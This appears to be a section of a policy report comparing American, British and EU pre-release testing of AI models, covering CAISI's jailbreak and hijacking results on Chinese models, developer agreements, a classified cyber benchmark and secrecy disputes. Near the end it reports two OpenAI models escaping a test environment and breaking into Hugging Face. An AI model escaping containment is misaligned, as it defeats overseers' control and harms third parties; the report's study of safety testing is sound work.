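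The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Senator Ted Budd cited the DeepSeek findings in June 2026, when he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research. Budd (2026) argued that such reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, but attacks tailored to each model succeeded against it sooner than against the American closed models. Its safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 requests with an obviously malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks on software step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models,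 though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

CAISI pointed out that refusals matter less for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the model can remove them. CAISI also tested the American models with the filters that their developers add for the public, but tested the Chinese ones without any extra filters, as a company would receive them by download. The results are a reasonable guide for a company deciding what to run on its own servers, but are less informative about a service whose operator has added filters.

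### The test for party narratives

In its political test, CAISI asks a model questions on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive and counts how often the answers repeat the Communist Party's position. The DeepSeek assessment used 190 questions, which the models answered in their own words, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

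NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). The rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's models and 2 to 3% for the American ones (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 2025). The fourfold difference therefore describes the answers in Chinese better than those in English.

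Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as for DeepSeek R1-0528. These results do not support the claim in Just Security that CAISI found the alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Chinese, English and other languages. The three later assessments include no political results, although the Action Plan still called for them.

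A security institute has more reason to do this work if a model's political slant affects more than its answers about politics, and there is some evidence that it does. Just Security cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek R1 became up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A programmer could therefore get insecure code without asking the model about politics.

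### Political tests of American models

CAISI put some of its political questions to American models, including GPT-5 in the Kimi K2 assessment and the models it compared with DeepSeek. But GPT-5 had already been released, and the questions were about Chinese Communist Party narratives, so an American model could have repeated the talking points of the White House or its opponents and still scored well. CAISI has published no test of an unreleased American model for political slant. It may have run one privately, since it has not listed all of its evaluations, but none of its six tasks includes one.

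The United States has good reason to treat Chinese and American models differently. Foreign propaganda is a familiar concern of security agencies, and Chinese developers work under a government that censors them. If an American agency graded American chatbots on their politics before release, it could pressure companies to please whoever was in power, which would be close to the censorship that Lutnick complained about.

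The administration also judges the politics of American models, but through federal purchasing rules rather than testing. On the day it published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias. The order defines such bias to include diversity, equity and inclusion, and critical race theory, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

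CAISI's work on Chinese models also weakens the argument that Britain should leave bias out of public testing because a tester would have to decide what an unbiased answer is. CAISI made such decisions for 190 questions and published the scores. Its task was easier than a British tester's would be, because few people in Washington defend the Chinese Communist Party's version of history. For careers advice, though, a tester could avoid much of the difficulty by changing only the parents' income and comparing the answers.

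The procurement order is a poor substitute for a test before release. An agency checks a chatbot when considering whether to buy it, and by then the public may have been using it for months. A company that sells only to consumers does not have to meet the order's conditions.

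## The American agreements with developers

CAISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased American model, because the model is stored on the company's servers, whereas it can download a Chinese model with open weights. Five developers have agreed to give access: Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The government has not published any of the agreements, so outsiders know them mostly from two short announcements by NIST.

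### From safety risks to national security

The institute still had "Safety" in its name when it made the first two agreements. Under the memorandum of understanding that each company signed, the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from 29 August 2024. The institute and the companies would study how to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and reduce those risks, and NIST promised research "across a range of risk areas". The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

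On 5 May 2026, NIST announced the three new agreements under the heading of national-security testing. CAISI would assess what frontier models can do and advance "the state of AI security". Companies could still use the findings to improve their products, and the agreements would now also help the government understand the international competition over AI. NIST had not used the phrase "national security" in its first announcement. This time it did not use the word "safety" and no longer mentioned the British institute.

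The administration was becoming more worried about AI at the time, specifically about security. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering an order on cyber security and on clearing new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Officials wanted early access to find threats ranging from cyber-attacks to military misuse, wrote Rozen (2026) in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

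NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. It did not name the companies, but a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The updated agreements must therefore date from after the White House published the plan in July 2025.

It is unclear how much the two companies' agreements changed. If the 2024 memoranda listed a wide range of risks, the renegotiation may have dropped some from the list. If they only promised access to models, the government may instead have added terms on classified work or competition with China. NIST attributed the change to new government instructions, not to a request from the companies.

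### The terms NIST has described

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research. NIST has not said how long before release developers must provide a model. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary window of up to 30 days for some models with strong cyber capabilities, but CAISI might have only a few days for other models.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which are suitable for testing misuse. To compare careers advice, CAISI would need the public version, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also change how it gives advice. CAISI can evidently get versions with safeguards too, since it tested Anthropic's filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

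The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are facilities and computer networks the government has approved for secret information. If CAISI uses the developer's ordinary servers to ask a model about a weakness in a real weapons programme, the question may reveal what American intelligence knows. On a classified system, officials can ask the question and compare the answer with secret material. But the developer's engineers may not have clearance to see the results, and the public almost certainly won't see them. NIST did not say how often CAISI tests models this way.

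Much of the secret knowledge belongs to other agencies, which send experts to the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (November 2024) lists founding members including ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Pentagon's AI office and the agency that protects civilian computer networks and infrastructure. The members develop tests together, assess national-security risks and carry out red teaming.

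NIST listed the taskforce's subjects as radiological, nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". So the Biden administration had already organised other agencies' help around national security while promising to cover the full spectrum of risks. None of the founding members enforces discrimination or consumer protection law. More agencies had joined by May 2026, but NIST did not name them.

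CAISI runs the evaluations. NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate" and regularly provide feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead described TRAINS as the body that would evaluate the models.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That figure seems to include assessments after release, and several evaluations may concern the same model, so it isn't a count of models tested before release. NIST had published detailed reports on only a handful of models by then.

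NIST also wrote that the agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. This is the best public hint about whether a developer must approve each new type of test. It suggests that the agreements do not list the permitted tests, because CAISI would have to renegotiate such a list whenever models acquired a new ability. But the flexibility may apply only to national-security tests.

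### The texts and who has asked for them

NIST refused to share the 2024 memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", a spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements in May 2026 either, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its copy of the new announcement from its website. Rozen found that the link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

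Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell which risks CAISI may test for, how long it keeps a model, whether the developer can stop it from publishing a result, or what happens if a company withdraws.

None of the known requests under the American Freedom of Information Act asked for the developers' agreements. The journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST for the minutes and agendas of its AI consortium, and the request is marked as completed (Feathers, in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). Those records would mention the agreements only if consortium members discussed them.

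On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the executive order's framework for reviewing models and for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Its request to the Commerce Department, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), went to the bureau that controls exports, not to NIST. According to its *Complaint* (2026), none of the four had produced any records by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued.

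The government then released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld in full another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did so despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

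Disclosure requests have not produced CAISI's agreements, but that does not mean a court has allowed NIST to withhold them. A request for the agreements themselves might do better. NIST could probably redact technical details as confidential business information, but it would have more trouble arguing that a list of risk areas is a trade secret.

Who receives the results is also becoming less clear. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article carried by ABC News, that by November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the findings could be altered or muted to please the technology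 industry, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more money. Anthropic and OpenAI originally made their agreements with a technical agency, but if these accounts are right, political staff may now learn of weaknesses in the companies' models before the public does.

### How voluntary the agreements are

A developer can legally refuse CAISI's tests, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 the department's export-control bureau issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy wrote that the government had never before used its export-control authority to control access to an AI model. The organisation also alleged that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement later in June to limit its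 most advanced models to government-vetted partners.

Although neither case was about what CAISI may test for, a company that has watched the department take a rival's product off the market in ninety minutes would think carefully before refusing CAISI an extra week of cyber testing. The government could probably use the same pressure to get a bias test if it wanted one. Developers' reluctance therefore explains missing tests less well in America than it would in Britain, where the institute depends on foreign companies' goodwill.

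The White House has also obtained promises that do not involve CAISI. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by the end of the month they would set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and hire external auditors. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors could look at harms outside CAISI's mandate, but they would not be public testers because the developers would hire them.

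### Microsoft's agreements with both institutes

Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and AISI offer the best comparison of the two governments, because the company announced both in the same post, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Both agreements cover testing Microsoft's frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing risks to national security and "large-scale public safety". Microsoft described the research with each institute separately.

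| Area | With CAISI | With AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main research | Better ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour, misuse and failures | Ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards |
| Shared materials | Frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing safety, security and robustness | None listed |
| Existing Microsoft work | Research and tools for detecting compromised models | None listed |
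| Effects on users | None listed | How conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts" |

Microsoft likened its work with CAISI to stress-testing a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes. Testers put a model under strain, for example by trying to trick it into misbehaving, and record the procedure so that others can repeat it. This method could be used to test for almost any harm. For example, testers could count biased careers advice as a failure and use the same procedure to check each new model for it. But Microsoft did not mention harms of this kind when it described the American work.

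The British research has a subject of its own, conversations in sensitive contexts. *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the same day, describes this as part of the institute's research on societal resilience. Neither AISI nor Microsoft defined "sensitive contexts". Conversations in which a person tells a chatbot about a bereavement or thoughts of suicide would presumably count, and so might those of lonely users who come to depend on the imagined companion chatbot.

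This research may not involve testing before release, since AISI could do all of it on products that Microsoft already sells. The British agreement therefore doesn't ensure that a public body will test models for emotional dependence before release, but it gives AISI a partner with many users and a reason to develop methods it could later try on an unreleased model. Neither agreement, as announced, mentions bias.

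### Why only the British agreement mentions users

Microsoft's preferences cannot easily explain the difference, because the company was willing to let a public body study sensitive conversations in Britain. It may have been less willing in the United States, where lawyers could use an American agency's finding that a chatbot harmed vulnerable people. There is no evidence that CAISI asked for such research and Microsoft refused.

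Other companies' agreements also seem to follow each government's priorities. Google DeepMind's British memorandum includes societal resilience, but NIST mentioned nothing similar when it announced the company's American agreement. Anthropic agreed to work on "safety risks" with the American institute in August 2024 and on security risks with Britain six months later, on the day Kyle renamed AISI. The developers' own preferences probably don't explain these differences, because they would have had to change with each government. However, developers can adopt a government's preferred wording without changing what they let it test.

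Microsoft wrote that testing for national-security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. This is a good reason for both agreements to cover security, but it doesn't explain why only one covers conversations with users, since studying those conversations requires no secret information.

AISI has more relevant experience than CAISI. Its staff have run trials on emotional dependence and large experiments on persuasion, while CAISI has published nothing comparable. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. It has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported in the article carried by ABC News. Fall's predecessor had lasted only days. With so little money and no permanent director, CAISI would struggle to run studies like AISI's.

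The American government has plenty of psychologists. The National Institutes of Health fund research on mental health and already belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, presumably because of their knowledge of biology. CAISI could borrow a psychologist from them, much as it borrows weapons scientists from the Energy Department, if its mandate gave it a reason to ask. CAISI's lack of expertise on users may therefore result largely from its mandate.

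Of the possible explanations for which risks each institute tests, its mandate fits the evidence best. None of CAISI's six tasks concerns how chatbots affect their users, and the government openly rewrote its earlier agreements to match CAISI's instructions. In Britain, Kyle told AISI not to focus on bias but did not tell it to stop studying psychological effects. AISI's announced work with Microsoft likewise covers sensitive conversations but not bias.

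This comparison rests on two short announcements, in which Microsoft and the governments chose what to mention. The British strand may have begun because one researcher already knew somebody at Microsoft, and the American agreement may allow similar work that nobody thought worth mentioning. The texts of the agreements would also show how easily CAISI could add such a study. If Microsoft granted general access for evaluations, the commerce secretary could allow the study with a new instruction, but if the agreement permits only national-security tests, Microsoft would also have to accept an amendment.

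## The June 2026 executive order and the classified cyber benchmark

CAISI's agreements are one way for the American government to see a model before its release. President Trump created another on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most secret networks, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises. The new process measures a model's cyber capabilities, and most details of the process are secret. By 9 June officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its own findings, which makes it much harder to say which risks the American government tests for.

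### How section 3 works

O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. An early draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's new caution partly to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that attackers might use it to break into sensitive systems.

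Most of the order is about defending computer networks, but section 3 deals with unreleased models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified way of measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
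2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
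5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does, though press reports often describe them as a month's review before public release. If the partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government could first see it 44 days before public release. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer that gives the government three days has still taken part. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that in August officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves the developer less time to act on them.

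Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the NSA cannot use it to make a company submit a model or to block a launch. But the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models. A legal analysis on Mondaq warned that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks extra scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

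The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the whole process. But Commerce is not among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, and the order does not mention CAISI.

### Which models are covered

Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered, nor would one that excelled only at changing people's political opinions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that gaps in coverage could result from narrow criteria, a review that was too short, or a major developer's refusal to take part.

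For the leading general-purpose models, the gap in biology may be small. Companies train these models to do many things well, so one that excels at biology will probably meet the cyber threshold too. A model trained mainly on biological data might not. Even when a model is covered, reviewers could be confined to cyber tests, because the order allows conditions on how the government uses its access.

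The voluntary framework, which sets out how developers take part, seems to add further conditions. According to Axios' sources, it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, but the order bases the threshold on cyber capabilities, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cyber-security assessments. The extra conditions therefore probably reduce the number of covered models.

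They exclude open models, which is odd if the aim is to find dangers before release. A developer can add filters to a closed model after launch or take it offline, but cannot recall an open model that people have downloaded. The framework reportedly also says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they might include open models later.

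The framework also seems likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. It would not cover the imagined companion chatbot, which runs on a modest model with no hacking ability, even if the chatbot harmed millions of lonely users.

### What CAISI still tests

The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers, so the government now has two routes to an unreleased model.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
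|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Which models | Those of five developers with known agreements | Models above a classified cyber threshold, reportedly only closed ones |
| What the tests cover | National-security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber capabilities |
| Length of access | Not published | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
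| Reports on American models | Two, both in 2024 | None |

The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Gizmodo, reported that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. In July, Johnson of CyberScoop wrote that CAISI had tested models for offensive hacking and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and that the White House had made the centre one of its main ways of judging whether a new model was a big advance in "cyber or other capabilities". CAISI may therefore have more influence than the order suggests.

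CAISI could still test a model that is dangerous in biology but weak at hacking, if the developer has an agreement with it. Neither CAISI's testing nor the classified benchmark is known to cover discrimination or emotional dependence.

It is unclear how the two routes are meant to work together. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. If both groups want to test the same model in the same few weeks, the developer may give priority to the group acting under the president's order, and CAISI could have less time to test for biological risks.

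CAISI's director, Chris Fall, also resigned while the agencies were writing the framework, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head as well, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

### The halt to public reports

The Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. It linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

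The concern is reasonable for some findings. Attackers who read that a model is unusually good at breaking one kind of software would know where to use it. An overall score, such as the share of hacking challenges a model solved, is much less useful to them.

The government also allowed CAISI to publish cyber results for two Chinese models in July, after the instruction. If such results help attackers, the risk should be greater for models that people can download and run without filters. A better argument for treating the models differently is that CAISI can privately report a weakness to an American developer, which can fix it before launch, but can protect users of a Chinese model mainly by warning them. A less flattering explanation is that the reports on Chinese models showed American ones ahead. There is too little public evidence to choose between these explanations.

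CAISI does not appear to have published a report on an American model since the instruction. The July assessments include American models' scores only for comparison, and in late November the news section of NIST's CAISI page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment. However, reports on American models were not appearing regularly before the halt either. The last detailed ones, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, seem to date from late 2024, a year and a half before the instruction.

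CAISI still publishes work on evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, asks for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do something. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, developed with CAISI, also came out after the halt. Outsiders can therefore learn something about how CAISI thinks evaluators should test models, but not what it has found in its own tests of American models.

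Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter four days later. Besides his point about unsafe Chinese models, Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. He praised the NSA's cyber expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI rather than replace it.

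He asked the White House only to allow publication "to the extent possible", so officials could grant his request and still withhold every report on an American model. Both CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek.

CAISI's pause in publishing its research was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. The framework was ready by 1 August, but the Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing. Either officials consider the order only partly implemented, or the pause has lasted longer than intended.

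### The framework that only companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished on time, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

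Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. Researchers, allied governments and uninvited companies did not know its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that some in the industry feared uninvited companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. If so, the secrecy would reduce the number of models the government tests.

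Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit access during the 30-day review and keep detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The AI Now Institute noted that, judging by the leaks, the framework did not seem to address many of the central concerns about AI safety.

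Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August, Semafor reported. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it.

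After suing, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list attached to the reply. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the national-security exemption, which applies to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless parts of the document are classified or somebody classified it later.

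In another 28 records, mostly emails, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. So the government was already deciding who could use at least one model early. The list does not identify the model, the companies or the tests.

### The argument over secret testing

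Everyone in this dispute could agree that some of the material should stay secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would stop measuring real ability. Publishing a question based on a weakness in a real weapons system would reveal that American officials know about the weakness. Publishing the threshold would let a developer keep a model's score just below it, and might show a foreign government what level of attack worries the NSA.

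These arguments apply less well to the framework. People familiar with the matter told Mitchell that its defenders cited national security and said the document would keep changing. The second reason is weak, since governments often publish rules and then amend them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued, in a post quoted by Nolan (2026), that the framework is a rulebook for protecting the public, so it doesn't work if only the companies know the rules.

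Mingyan Liu makes a more technical criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process can catch an error. For example, a dangerous model might have trouble with a test's software tools, as o1 did in 2024, and fail for that reason alone. The NSA would then class it as not covered.

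The order is less clear on this point than Liu suggests. It says the NSA's director determines the threshold, but only that "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model meets it. The framework may give that decision to someone other than the director. If it does, publishing that part of the framework would answer much of the criticism.

Liu's remedy would keep the tests classified. She wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take more money and time, which could be a problem because the review lasts at most 30 days. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Her proposals would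 make the cyber measurements more reliable, but would not extend testing to other kinds of risk.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, calls for consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Public benchmarks let outsiders find mistakes, but developers can also train on them. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a mix of public and private questions, which is a reasonable compromise for cyber tests. Secrecy is less useful in a test for biased careers advice, because knowing the method wouldn't help an attacker.

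Representative Lori Trahan objects to both the secrecy and the choice of agency. According to Nolan, she argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The choice of agency affects which risks are tested, because the NSA has little reason to study teenagers' careers or lonely people's conversations. A civilian agency might have more reason to, but CAISI is already a civilian agency, and its mandate still limits its evaluations to national security.

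### Telling an untested risk from a secret test

Even before June 2026, the lack of a published test for a harm was weak evidence that nobody had tested for it, and the halt has made it weaker. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that CAISI tests American models for persuasion. If CAISI published a random half of its tests, the lack of a report on persuasion would reduce that chance to one in three. If CAISI publishes none, the chance remains one in two.

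How much this matters depends on the harm. Whatever is published, a secret American test for discrimination is unlikely because discrimination is outside CAISI's six tasks, the order does not cover it, and officials would have no security reason to hide such a test.

Whether the government tests for persuasion is harder to judge, because it could treat foreign propaganda as a threat to national security and test for it in secret. The same uncertainty applies to loss of control. Mitchell recalled that in July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This gave the government a strong reason to test whether other models would do the same, and it may have done so without telling the public.

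The uncertainty also affects people who might fill the gaps. A university that wants to study persuasion cannot tell whether it would be repeating secret government work. AISI prefers work that others are not doing, so it needs to know what the Americans test. The two institutes may share this information privately, but the public and most researchers do not have access to it.

The government could remove much of this uncertainty by naming the domains it has tested for each model, without publishing questions or scores. The list would also reveal which domains were untested, and a hostile government might find that useful. But the two institutes set a precedent in 2024, when they disclosed that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for biological risks, although AISI kept its findings secret.

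## The European Commission's legal power to test models

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), can order a developer to give it access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the Commission this power, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The power covers harms that the British and American institutes are not known to test for before release, including threats to fundamental rights. However, it probably applies only once a model is on the market, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used it to test one.

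### From a request for documents to a recall

The power covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers.

The office would normally start by requesting documents and information, such as the results of a developer's own tests. If these do not show whether the company is obeying the law, the office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the provision, also lets the office evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office, might prompt such an evaluation. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to *The Scientific Panel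 of Independent Experts* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, describes the access the Commission can demand, which may include the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose limits that would seriously hinder the test, and it may have to switch off its logs so that it cannot see what the evaluators did.

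A developer could hardly narrow these tests by offering only the public version of a model, as it can with AISI, because evaluators who had the weights could remove the model's refusals themselves. Switching off the logs would also prevent the developer from collecting the questions in a bias test and training its next model to do well on them.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. After an AISI test, by contrast, the developer alone decides what to do.

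A company that ignores such a request or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the 3% limit for all these offences.

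### The risks developers must assess

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and can expect more questions from the Commission.

According to CSET, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as harm to democratic processes. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas they must consider as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being.

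The table compares these duties with what the British and American governments have told their institutes to work on.

| Risk | Code of Practice | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Developer must always assess it | Chemical and biological weapons in its mandate | In its mandate |
| Cyber-attack | Developer must always assess it | In its mandate | In its mandate |
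| Loss of control | Developer must always assess it | In its mandate | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation | Developer must always assess it | Studies persuasion, but has published no test before release | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
| Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights | Developer must assess it if it identifies a systemic risk | Told not to focus on bias | Not named |

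The European list of risks is closer to the British list of 2023 than to either institute's present mandate. It includes harmful manipulation, which signatories must assess for every new model, whereas AISI can choose whether to run its persuasion experiments on a new model.

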